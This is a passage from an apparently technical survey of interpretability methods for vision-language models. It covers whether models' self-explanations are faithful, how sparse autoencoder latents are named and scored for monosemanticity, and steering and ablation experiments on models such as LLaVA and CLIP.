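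They then showed online participants the question, the model's answer and the explanation, but not the image, and asked them to judge whether the answer was correct. Each version of the study had 30 participants and 300 judgements per collection. On A-OKVQA, a collection of questions that require general knowledge, showing the product of the scores raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with showing the explanation alone, and lowered the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. These figures exclude "unsure" responses. The method has not yet been tested with blind users.

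These scores help people decide whether to trust an answer, but they don't measure whether the explanation is faithful. If the model answered "noon" because it misread the shadows, the explanation "the shadows show that the sun is at its highest point" accurately describes its mistake. But it would get a lower visual fidelity score because the image doesn't show this. Someone investigating errors should therefore keep explanations that fail the visual check, since they may point to the cause.

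### How a visible concept can fail to be the cause

Suppose a user shows a model a photo of a dog on a leash and asks, "What animal is on the leash?" The model answers "A dog" and, when asked why, cites the fur and the snout. Both are visible and plausible reasons, but the word "leash" in the question may have been enough to produce the answer. The model has both the photo and its answer as input when it writes the explanation, so it can pick out features that suit a dog however it arrived at the answer. If it still answered "A dog" to a photo of a cat on a leash, the fur and the snout would be poor explanations of its original answer.

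A model can even give visual reasons without an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images but did not supply the images. Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. On six standard tests, four leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without the images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. It outscored leading vision-language models and radiologists on the held-out test, and wrote visual explanations comparable to theirs.

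Prior knowledge can also override a reason the model has just given. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) used line drawings with 0% to 100% of the object coloured in. They asked five models how much of an object must be red for it to be called red, and then what colour the object was. In one case, GPT-5-mini gave a threshold of 50%, described an apple as "predominantly white" and still answered "red". Its answers contradicted its threshold in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a typical colour, although it could estimate the coloured share accurately. The models' answers matched their thresholds more often for abstract shapes with a similar amount of colour. The 173 human participants also departed from their stated thresholds on half-coloured drawings, but about equally for objects and shapes. Nemitz and colleagues attribute these departures to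 misjudged proportions.

### Explanation first or answer first

An explanation can influence the answer only if the model writes it first. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) changed only the order of explanation and answer and counted how often the answer stayed the same. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B on A-OKVQA, e-SNLI-VE (deciding whether a sentence fits an image) and Winoground (matching images with captions that use the same words in different arrangements). The table shows some of the results before any fine-tuning. Performance is accuracy, except on contradictions, where it is the F1 score.

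| Task | Model | Explanation first | Answer first | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, 1,075 easy questions | Qwen | 86.2% | 87.8% | 91.5% |
| | LLaVA | 76.7% | 76.0% | 82.2% |
| A-OKVQA, 70 hard questions | Qwen | 80.0% | 75.7% | 82.2% |
| | LLaVA | 65.7% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| e-SNLI-VE, sentence contradicts image | Qwen | 79.2% | 52.1% | 58.1% |
| | LLaVA | 62.4% | 75.6% | 63.5% |
| Winoground, find the image for the second caption | Qwen | 55.5% | 82.5% | 71.5% |
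| | LLaVA | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.7% |

Liang and colleagues treat a stable answer as a sign that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. This inference is weak, because an explanation with no influence would also leave the answer unchanged. On Winoground, for example, LLaVA gave the same answer in 98.7% of cases because it nearly always chose the first image, whatever it wrote about the pictures. A changed answer is more informative, since it suggests that writing the explanation affected the outcome. However, some changes may come from badly formatted replies, which were more common when the explanation came first.

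Fine-tuning on explanations made answers more stable, raising LLaVA's consistency on contradictions from 63.5% to 92.4%. But the explanations could still conflict with the answers. When asked what the orange vehicles at an airport were for, the fine-tuned LLaVA correctly chose "air traffic", but its explanation described them as passenger shuttles.

Asking for reasons before the answer may also change the answer. To explain what the model says in ordinary use, a user should therefore get the answer with the usual prompt and then ask for reasons.

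### Removing the image and restoring it

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested an easily checked claim about whether the model's answer depends on the image at all. In the film task, for example, a model read a plot summary without the poster and listed the film's genres. It also predicted which genres it would list if it had the poster, and said whether the summary was sufficient. The researchers then supplied the poster and compared the new answer with the prediction. They also did the reverse, starting with the poster.

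They tested ten models on four tasks. Two mathematical tasks presented the same information as text and as a picture, and a driving task divided six camera views into two sets of three. Each task had two starting conditions, making 80 comparisons in total. The table shows medians for each task.

| Task | Model predicted a change | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Whether a function is even or odd | 0.0% | 7.4% |
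| Maximum flow through a network | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | 1.8% | 28.7% |

Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of the 80 comparisons, and in the other two they never changed. The film figure counts any difference in the list of genres as a change, but a looser rule still gave 62.9%. Asking for a self-report can itself change an answer, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the same prompt before and after restoring the input. The gap remained large. The prompts also told models that repeating their current answer was acceptable. Without this statement, the median predicted change on films rose from 10.3% to 32.0% in the two models tested, so part of the gap depends on the wording.

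When a model reported that it lacked information, the report was usually correct. On films, restoring the missing input changed the answer in a median of 77.6% of these cases. But the models had reported missing information for only 13.9% of the answers that changed, so a claim that nothing is missing deserves less trust.

When given both the summary and the poster, the models also overstated how often one input was enough. By their own reports, they needed both for 14.3% of films, but neither input alone reproduced their answer for 38.0%. These results concern whole inputs, and there is little reason to expect more accurate reports about something as specific as a snout.

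The driving task gave a more favourable result. Human annotators had marked which set of cameras contained the evidence for each answer. When a model's report named a single set, it matched the annotation 97.3% of the time. Models can therefore be good at locating relevant evidence, although this task had only 55 questions. Javadov and colleagues point out that a model can name the right cameras even if its answer didn't depend on them.

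### From a stated reason to an explanation

Self-reports can still say something useful about a model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 language models to judge cases such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain their answers. Five other models then predicted the answers to similar cases, with and without the explanations. The measure was

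gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of prediction errors that an explanation removes, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 84% is a gain of 20%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37%, and a model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. However, 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The cases were written descriptions, so the models did not have to recognise anything in an image.

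A self-report is a good source of hypotheses when the model is closed, or when a user wants concepts that might not be on any word list. It works best for concepts that a user can see and change. It is less reliable when the question hints at the answer, or when the object has a typical colour or shape that the model may report whether or not the image shows it.

A user can test a stated concept on a closed model by editing the image. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues expanded their earlier version of this test to 300 image–question pairs in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026). A language model extracts up to two cited concepts from the tested model's explanation, and an image editor changes them one after the other. Software checks that each edit stayed mostly within the intended area. The tested model then answers again and explains its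 new answer. It passes if the answer fits the edited image and the explanation no longer relies on what the edit removed. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.60 out of 1, and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.57.

A model does not always fail the test when its answer stays the same. If it recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen, it can pass while still answering "car" after the headlights are removed, as long as it stops citing them. The user can then remove the cited features together. Ding and colleagues take a pass to mean only that the test found no inconsistency, not that the explanation is faithful. The best evidence of faithfulness is a changed answer after an edit that should change it.

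For the dog on the leash, a user would first ask the question without the photo. If the model still answers "A dog", the wording of the question may be responsible. The user would then replace the snout with a cat's face and, as a control, make a similar-sized change to something the model did not mention, such as the background. "Snout" becomes a credible explanation if only the first edit changes the answer and the same happens with other photos.

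The user also has to test concepts that the model left out. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines faithfulness as a match between each concept's measured effect on the answer and the effect that the explanations imply. A model falls short of this standard if it cites concepts that have no effect or omits ones that have a large effect. If the model never mentions the leash, the user has to think of editing it to find out whether it affected the answer.

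## Naming concepts and checking that people understand them

A latent from a sparse autoencoder is identified only by a number, whereas the reasons a model reports for itself are already in words. Someone therefore has to name the latent before it can appear in an explanation. The name is a hypothesis about what activates the latent and can be wrong, and some latents have no single meaning.

### Where the names come from

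The simplest way to name a latent is to look at the images that activate it most strongly. Pach and colleagues labelled a latent in CLIP "pencil" this way. A person can do this for a few dozen latents, but not for a dictionary with 131,072 of them.

If the dictionary describes CLIP's image vectors, the nearest word can serve as the name. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's vectors for captioned web images, without using the captions. They then encoded the 20,000 most frequent English words with CLIP's text encoder. If dₖ is the concept vector of latent k and t(v) is the vector of word v, then

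name of latent k = the word v with the largest cos(dₖ, t(v))

If latent k were the only active one, the autoencoder's reconstruction would point along dₖ. The chosen name is therefore the word that best matches an image containing only that latent's concept. The names included "turquoise", "striped", "sunglasses" and "asleep", and the images that activated "asleep" most strongly showed sleeping animals of different species.

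Every latent gets a name this way, even if no word on the list suits it, but a low cosine can indicate a poor match. Rao and colleagues showed people the images that most strongly activated latents with high, intermediate and low cosines, and asked whether the images shared a concept and whether the name fitted. Participants found the images less consistent as the cosine fell. A low cosine may therefore mean that the list lacks the right word or that the latent has no clear meaning.

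A multimodal model can instead write the label from example images. For example, the method in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and Thai, 2024) collects the images that activate a unit most, keeps the subset that are most similar to one another, and asks the model to describe them. The label can be a phrase, and the method doesn't need a word list. But the filtering may discard unusual images that would have shown that the description is too narrow.

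The labelling model must also be able to name what an image shows. *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations* (Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues, 2026) tested this on regions of images, using models that had not been trained for the task. For PASCAL-Part, which has 20 kinds of object and 89 kinds of part, the models chose a label from a list. For ADE20K, which has about 3,000 labels, they wrote one word, and a text encoder matched it to the closest label. The table shows how often the final label was exactly right.

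| Model | PASCAL-Part, objects | PASCAL-Part, parts | ADE20K, objects | ADE20K, parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6 (7B) | 62.2% | 15.5% | 4.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 79.2% | 37.7% | 14.2% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 81.0% | 41.5% | 19.3% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (32B) | 88.6% | 51.1% | 26.6% | 43.7% |

The ADE20K figures probably understate the models' ability, because a sensible word counts as an error if it leads to a different label from the official one. The gap between objects and parts on PASCAL-Part is more informative. It suggests that part labels such as "beak" or "wheel" need more checking than object labels such as "bird" or "car", at least with models of this size. In a preliminary test, enlarging the crops raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on parts from 44.2% to 51.0%.

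### Why the strongest images can mislead

Suppose the five strongest images for a latent all show green parrots in trees. "Parrot" is the obvious name, but the latent might respond to green feathers or to foliage, which are also in all five images. Weaker activations can separate these possibilities:

| Image | If the latent responds to parrots | If it responds to green feathers | If it responds to foliage |
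|---|---|---|---|
| Green parrot in a tree | Active | Active | Active |
| Grey parrot in a bare cage | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Green hummingbird at a feeder | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Fern | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

If the fern activates the latent at 40% of its maximum and the grey parrot doesn't activate it at all, "foliage" is a much better name than "parrot".

Real latents can mislead in the same way. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent in a CLIP autoencoder that activates most strongly on images of polar bears and ice, but also activates more weakly on images of sports and food. A user who saw only the top five images would be confident in a name that covers only part of what activates the latent.

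Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, found a latent that a model had labelled from example images as a bird perched on a blossoming branch, although it apparently responded to the branches. They therefore tried naming latents without example images. They give the model a blank white image, add the latent's concept vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, at every position in a layer of the vision encoder, and ask the model what it sees. For the bird latent, the model described thin, intertwined branches with berries.

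Ferrando and colleagues tested each name by having an image generator draw pictures from it. They calculated the probability that a generated picture would activate the latent more than a random photograph would, where 0.5 is chance. For Gemma 3, the blank-image method scored 0.675. Labelling from the five images that activated the latent most strongly, with heatmaps marking the active regions, scored 0.791. Adding the concept vector while showing those same images raised the score to 0.838. The blank image alone is a poor replacement for examples, but it is a useful check because names from the strongest images were generally better when the two methods agreed.

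The researchers also examined 300 latents for which the two methods differed most in how well their names matched the active regions. With heatmaps, labels based on the strongest images named an animal instead of the background for 125 of Gemma 3's latents. Adding the concept vector reduced this only to 116. Hiding the inactive parts of the images reduced it to 23, but names from masked images scored lower on the image-generator test, at 0.723, probably because a labeller needs some context to recognise what the active region shows. The counts don't show how common the error is overall because these latents were chosen for disagreement.

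A name based on images describes what activates a latent, while a name obtained by adding the latent's vector describes the vector's effect on the model's text. Pach and colleagues report a latent for golden retrievers that could make LLaVA write about dogs of any kind, so "golden retriever" is the right name for what activates the latent, but "dog" is closer to its effect.

### Comparing images that differ in one concept

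If every example of a latent shows a parrot in a tree, the best contrast would be the same tree without the parrot. Such pairs are rare among real photographs, so Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, generated them. They start with an image's vector z and a concept vector v, and move z until the concept has a chosen activation a\*:

z\* = z + (a\* − a(z)) v / ‖v‖²

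Here a(z) is the concept's current activation, measured along v. Dividing by ‖v‖² makes the new activation exactly a\*. The researchers edit the vector once with a high target and once with a low one, and an image generator turns both edited vectors into pictures. For a latent that responds to glasses, the pictures should show the same face with and without glasses. A multimodal model then labels the concept from several such pairs.

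To test a label, the researchers give GPT-4.1 the label and up to 200 new images, half of which activate the latent. GPT-4.1 decides which images fit the label, and the researchers use the F1 score to compare its decisions with the activations. Random answers would score about 50%. The researchers tested latents from vision encoders on computer-generated faces, tissue samples and satellite images. GPT-4.1 wrote the labels, and Qwen3-VL-8B wrote a second set for the faces.

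| Comparison images shown to the labeller | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL-8B | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 52.9% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random images with low activation | 65.9% | 66.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Most similar real images | 59.7% | 59.0% | 63.4% | 61.8% |
| Generated counterparts | 67.2% | 64.7% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Generated pairs beat random images only on faces, and only when GPT-4.1 wrote the labels, by 1.3 percentage points. When Qwen3-VL-8B wrote them, the pairs did 2.2 points worse than random images. On tissue and satellite images, the pairs did worse than no comparison. Meissen and colleagues explain that glasses or a hat can be removed from a face, but "open water" has no clear counterpart. In the parrot example, an image generator could remove the bird from the tree, but removing the foliage would mean replacing most of the picture. Random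 comparison images are therefore the better default, and they don't require training an image generator for each kind of image.

The choice of positive examples mattered more consistently. Labels for tissue images scored 69.9% when the examples came from the upper 60% of the latent's activations, and 63.6% when they came from the most extreme activations. Labels for satellite images scored 71.2% with examples from the upper half and 65.0% with the most extreme ones. One reason is that extreme cases can be outliers. A latent for pale tissue staining may respond most strongly to an empty slide. The selection procedure of Hoang-Xuan and colleagues, which favours strongly activating images that resemble one another, did about as badly as choosing the most extreme examples for both tissue and satellite images. Strongly activating examples worked well for the face images, which are more uniform.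 Showing 24 examples instead of one improved the labels on all three collections.

A good score doesn't guarantee the right label. Meissen and colleagues also applied their procedure to 14 known attributes of the faces, using concept vectors from trained classifiers. It labelled "red lipstick" as dark or black lipstick, and "dark hair" as visible natural hair without a head covering. Even so, the generated labels averaged 85.2%, close to the 88.2% of the true ones. The researchers warn that a wrong label can score well if it is correlated with the right one. For example, "parrot" would score well as a label for foliage if most test images with foliage also contained parrots.

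### Measuring whether a latent has one meaning

No name will fit a latent that responds to unrelated things. To find such latents, Pach and colleagues developed the MonoSemanticity score, the average similarity of a latent's images, weighted by how strongly they activate it:

MS = Σ ãₙ ãₘ sₙₘ / Σ ãₙ ãₘ, with both sums over all pairs of images n < m

Here ãₙ is the latent's activation on image n, rescaled so that its lowest value in the collection is 0 and its highest is 1. The similarity sₙₘ is the cosine between the vectors for images n and m from a separate encoder, usually DINOv2. Suppose a latent has rescaled activations of 1.0 and 0.8 on two photographs of parrots, 0.2 on a photograph of a fern, and 0 on every other image.

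| Pair | Similarity | Weight | Similarity × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parrot and second parrot | 0.9 | 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 0.720 |
| First parrot and fern | 0.2 | 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Second parrot and fern | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.016 |
| Total | | 1.16 | 0.776 |

The score is 0.776 / 1.16 = 0.67. If the fern's activation were 0.9, the score would fall to 0.40. So weaker activations also affect the score, but less than strong ones do.

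The formula in the study's preprint divides by N(N − 1), where N is the number of images, instead of by the total weight as in the published version above. It would give 0.26 for these three images, and even identical images would score 1 only if they all activated the latent fully. Both versions report the same scores for the latents, so the mistake was probably only in the printed equation.

Comparing every pair is slow for large collections. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues found an equivalent formula that needs only one pass through the images:

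MS = (‖Σ ãₙhₙ‖² − Σ ãₙ²) / ((Σ ãₙ)² − Σ ãₙ²)

where hₙ is the image's vector from the separate encoder, scaled to length 1. In the example, this is (3.232 − 1.68) / (4 − 1.68), which is again 0.67. For 65,536 images, the calculation took 1.2 seconds instead of 25 minutes.

This made it practical to reward high scores while training an autoencoder. With one autoencoder for CLIP, the score rose from 0.36 to 0.51 and reconstruction got only slightly worse. The polar-bear latent then responded mostly to bears at all activation strengths. Because training rewarded the score, its rise is not independent evidence. The share of a latent's images that belong to its most common class is more convincing evidence, and it also rose for every encoder and type of autoencoder tested.

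### What the scores and the user study show

The table gives the results of Pach and colleagues for CLIP's last layer. Width is a multiple of the number of original neurons.

| Width | Best latent, BatchTopK | Best latent, Matryoshka | Average latent, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
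| 8 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The highest latent score is a poor measure of a dictionary's quality. A latent active on only two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1.00, and a wider dictionary is more likely to contain such a latent. The average score is more useful, and it falls as width increases beyond fourfold.

The comparison with the original neurons also needs care, because an ordinary neuron activates at least slightly on nearly every image. Its score is therefore close to the average similarity of any two images in the collection, even though the images that activate it most strongly might have something in common. That average also depends on the encoder used to measure similarity. With CLIP, the original neurons score 0.48 and the average Matryoshka latent at fourfold width scores 0.62, a much smaller absolute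 gap. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that needs neither an external encoder nor concept labels.

The same dependence makes image and text scores hard to compare. Liao and colleagues report scores of 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text at layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL, and conclude that single-meaning concepts are harder to learn for images. That may be true, but the scores are comparable only if unrelated images and unrelated texts have similar baseline scores.

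To find out whether people agree with the score, Pach and colleagues asked 71 online workers 1,000 questions. Each question showed two sets of images, the 16 that most strongly activated each of two units, and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people answered each question, and the majority decided. They chose the higher-scoring unit in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 56.6% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. (The preprint's main text gave 79.0% overall, with a range from 55.7% to 93.5%.)

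This is good evidence that the score tracks visual similarity as people see it, but participants didn't have to name a concept. Sixteen photographs of green parrots in trees look alike whether the latent responds to parrots, feathers or foliage. Images can also look alike because they share a composition or texture that people have no word for. Conversely, the latent that Rao and colleagues named "asleep" has an obvious meaning, but DINOv2 may not represent sleeping cats and sleeping people similarly. Because participants saw only the images that activated each latent most strongly, the study doesn't test whether people would agree with the score about images that activate it more weakly.

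Choosing between two sets is also easier than understanding either, since a participant can pick one because the other is obviously a jumble. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) similarly objects that in earlier studies comparing vision models by forced choice, participants could find answers by elimination, so the chance level differed between models. A more direct test would give people a name and ask them to predict which new images activate the latent. Meissen and colleagues run this test with GPT-4.1 in place of people, which lets them test many labels but doesn't show that people would understand them.

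### Using words the reader knows

A correct name can be useless to someone who doesn't know the term. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for image classifiers. Experts supply the concepts and the rules that connect them to classes. In one example, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body or dense hind-leg hair. The method, FLUENT, selects a rule for each photograph and illustrates its terms for non-specialists. If the rule requires a concept, FLUENT highlights the part of the photograph whose removal most lowers that concept's score. If the rule excludes a concept, FLUENT shows another photograph that contains the concept.

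FLUENT scores each rule by combining the classifier's label with the outputs of separate concept detectors, taking into account how often each is wrong. Suppose there are two rules, "green and not fuzzy" for sweat bees and "fuzzy and not green" for bumblebees. The classifier is right 95% of the time and the detectors 90%, and each concept is present in half of the photographs. For one photograph, the classifier outputs "sweat bee", but the detectors report both green and fuzzy. The scores are

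sweat bee: 0.95 × (0.9 × 0.5) × (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.0214

bumblebee: 0.05 × (0.1 × 0.5) × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.0011

FLUENT would select the sweat-bee rule with 95% confidence, and the reader would read that the bee has no fuzzy body, although the detector found one. Selecting the rule this way is reasonable if the aim is to find the most likely one, but the classifier's answer then affects which rule is used to explain it.

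Across 12 vision encoders, the selected rule matched the expected rule for 43.8% to 98.2% of the bee photographs. The expected rule came from the species group, and nobody checked whether its concepts were visible in each photograph. On a synthetic test, one encoder gave more than 94% correct labels but only 54.0% correct rules, so a correct label doesn't mean the concepts are right. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the rules do not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning, and they leave user studies to future work.

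For a vision-language model, keeping the latent fixed and changing only its description is safer. The method of Rao and colleagues allows this because users can choose any word list, such as species names for an ornithologist or everyday words for a beginner. The new name needs the same test on unseen images as the old one, because an everyday word such as "bird" may be easier to understand but cover many images that don't activate the latent.

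## Testing whether a concept changes the output

A latent can respond reliably to leashes, and be correctly labeled "leash", without affecting the output "dog". Later layers may not use its direction, as in Zhang's experiment, where amplifying a readable signal barely changed the model's accuracy. The model may also hold the same information elsewhere, such as in other image tokens, so that losing one copy makes no difference. Or the wording of the question may already determine the answer. Looking at the images that activate a latent can't rule out these possibilities, so a researcher has to change the latent, run the remaining layers and compare the new output with the old one.

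### Four edits and what they show

Let h be an activation, zₖ the strength of latent k in it, dₖ the latent's concept vector and b the decoder's offset.

| Edit | New activation | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Set the latent to zero (ablation) | h − zₖdₖ | If the answer changes, the model needed the concept here |
| Clamp the latent to a value α | h + (α − zₖ)dₖ | If the answer changes, this amount of the concept can change it |
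| Add a concept vector v | h + αv | The same, for a vector from any source |
| Keep only a set S of latents | b + Σ zₖdₖ, summed over S | If the answer stays the same, the set is sufficient |

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do research with sparse autoencoders, uses the third edit and sets v to a latent's own concept vector.

Clamping and adding give weaker evidence about the original answer than the other two edits. If a model writes "dog" after a researcher inserts "leash" into a white image, "leash" can lead to "dog", but the model may still have relied on the snout when it saw the real photo.

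Ablation can also make important concepts look irrelevant if a researcher deletes them one at a time and checks only the model's answer. Suppose "dog" has a logit of 6, with 3 from "fur" and 3 from "snout", and its only rival, "cat", has a logit of 2. Deleting either concept alone leaves "dog" at 3, so the answer stays the same. Deleting both lowers "dog" to 0, and the model answers "cat". Measuring the logit of "dog" would reveal each concept's effect, since the logit falls by 3 when either is deleted.

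Many experiments replace h with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction. This also discards whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which can change the answer by itself. To isolate the edit's effect, experimenters can compare the edited reconstruction with an unedited one, or add only the difference between the two to h, as the formulas for the first two edits do. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) separated the effects of steering from those of reconstruction in tests on language models.

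### Clamping one latent in LLaVA

Pach and colleagues attached an autoencoder to the vision encoder of LLaVA 1.5 and clamped one latent at a time to the same value on every image token, leaving the language model and the prompt unchanged. In one example, they gave the model a white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the "pencil" latent, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and eventually mentioned only pencils.

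For a larger test, they asked the model to say what the image showed in exactly one word. They clamped the latent to 100 and used CLIP to measure the similarity between the answer and the 16 images that activated the latent most. They tested 1,000 latents on the white image and 10 latents on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For comparison, the similarity between ImageNet photographs and class names averaged 0.185 for random pairs, which serves as a lower bound, and 0.283 for correct pairs, which serves as an upper bound.

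| | White image | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity without steering | 0.212 | 0.211 |
| Similarity with steering | 0.259 | 0.263 |
| Rise as a share of the unsteered score | 22% | 25% |
| Rise as a share of the range between the bounds | 48% | 53% |

The improvement of about 22% that the preprint reports is the rise over the unsteered score, although the preprint relates it to the range between the bounds. That range is 0.283 − 0.185 = 0.098, and the rise of 0.047 on the white image is about half of it.

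The choice of denominator matters because even random pairs have a CLIP similarity of 0.185, which accounts for most of the unsteered score of 0.212. Subtracting 0.185 from both the unsteered and steered scores would give a rise from 0.027 to 0.074, or 174%. A percentage of the raw score is therefore a poor measure of steering strength. The share of the range is easier to interpret, although its bounds come from class names and single pictures rather than the model's answers and sets of 16 images.

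By that measure the effect is substantial, so changing one latent in the vision encoder can change what the language model writes. This doesn't show that LLaVA normally relies on these latents. The evidence that it does is more limited and comes from two photographs. When Pach and colleagues set the "knife" latent below zero, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the cutting board and the strawberries. A "laptop" latent behaved similarly. But a negative value doesn't just remove a concept; it pushes the activation in the opposite direction, possibly to a point that no real photograph produces.

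### How many latents can steer a model

Single examples can't show how common such latents are. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, estimated this for a small version of CLIP. They had it assign probabilities to 5,000 words for each image. They then clamped a latent to 150 on all patches and calculated

S = average over images of Σ (P′(w) − P(w))²

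where P(w) and P′(w) are the probabilities of word w before and after the edit. If the edit moves nearly all the probability to one word that had almost none before, S is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over n such words, S is about 1/n. The researchers called a latent steerable if S exceeded 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than ten equally likely words.

In one late layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled latents (11%) passed, and about 100 of them moved essentially all the probability to a single word. Across the deeper layers, typically 10–15% passed. A similar share of the original neurons were steerable, but the autoencoder has 64 times as many units. When a quarter of each were sampled, the latents could steer the output toward about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for the neurons.

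The other 85–90% may still be relevant. Joseph and colleagues point out that a latent may work only together with others, that the edit may push activations too far from normal, or that the vocabulary may lack the right word. One latent promoted "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", but none of them much more than the others. The score can also be misleadingly high. A latent that promoted "carrot" and "organization" equally would pass, because S measures how concentrated the effect is, not whether the words are related.

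Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether activating a latent moves the output toward the latent's name. They trained an autoencoder with 65,536 latents on LLaVA's vision encoder. They named each latent after the concept, out of 1,197, whose CLIP scores best matched the latent's activations across many images. The closeness of the match was the latent's interpretability score. For steerability, they used the white image and the one-word question again, clamped the latent to 50 and measured how similar the answer was to the name. They set the cut-off for each score at its average.

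| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 23,763 (36.3%) | 16,403 (25.0%) |
| High interpretability | 13,022 (19.9%) | 12,348 (18.8%) |

Of the latents with high interpretability, 49% also had high steerability, compared with 41% of those with low interpretability. A clear name is therefore a poor guide to whether a latent will steer the model. The percentages depend on the cut-offs, so they can't show that a fixed share of latents is useless. Some latents also score low on steerability because their names are slightly inaccurate. For example, one latent named "chocolate syrup" made LLaVA answer "cookie", and one named "prey animal" produced "fish".

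Kulkarni and colleagues then discarded the weakest latents, kept about 30,000, and added new units trained to represent concepts chosen by the user. Average steerability rose from 0.203 to 0.250. The improvement came mostly from discarding weak latents, since the retained latents alone averaged 0.252 and the new units averaged 0.219. The researchers also used the steerability score to decide which latents to keep, so the higher average is partly a result of that selection. The new units are still useful for testing concepts that the original autoencoder doesn't represent.

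A steering test may also fail because of the language model's limits. In blank-image tests, Ferrando and colleagues got better descriptions of latents from larger language models.

### Removing a concept and inserting another

Ablation is most informative when a researcher can predict how the output should change. Joseph and colleagues used CLIP to classify celebrities as male or female in a collection where hair colour and gender are correlated. They identified latents that were more active on photographs of blond people and set them to zero. Accuracy on the worst-classified combination of gender and hair colour rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, while zeroing random latents did not change the accuracy. The percentages are consistent with a group of 180 photographs, in which case the gain is only six correct answers. When the researchers selected latents by a looser rule that tolerated some losses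 in other groups, accuracy on this group rose to 86.7%.

The same approach worked better against misleading text. CLIP may classify a photograph as a tiger if someone writes "tiger" on it. The researchers deleted 495 latents associated with such text, about 1% of the total. Accuracy on three collections of these images rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by only 0.7 percentage points. This is good evidence that the latents, as a group, contributed to the mistakes, but it doesn't show which ones mattered.

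In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) removed one concept and inserted another at the same time. They trained a version of CLIP whose output is itself sparse, by making the output 72 times wider and setting negative values to zero. The version used for steering matched an ordinary CLIP's average accuracy of 75.1% on six image collections. They connected it to a language model through a small network that takes the sparse values directly as input, so editing those values introduces no reconstruction error.

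For each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, the researchers set the main latents for the correct label to zero, raised those for a randomly chosen label and asked the model for the picture's main subject. The answers moved away from the correct label and toward the new one. But at high strengths, changing more latents sharply increased the number of abnormally long, corrupted answers. They settled on a strength of 2 and only one or two latents.

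Because the researchers removed one concept and inserted another at the same time, it's unclear how much the removal contributed. The answers moved further from the correct label as the researchers strengthened the inserted concept, so it must have displaced the old concept to some extent. Testing the removal and the insertion separately would distinguish their effects. The results also apply to a newly trained model, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that insights from it don't transfer directly to existing versions of CLIP.

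### Concept vectors in six models

Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, added and subtracted concept vectors inside the language models of six vision-language systems from the Qwen, Gemma and LLaVA families. They calculated each vector from 100 pairs of images:

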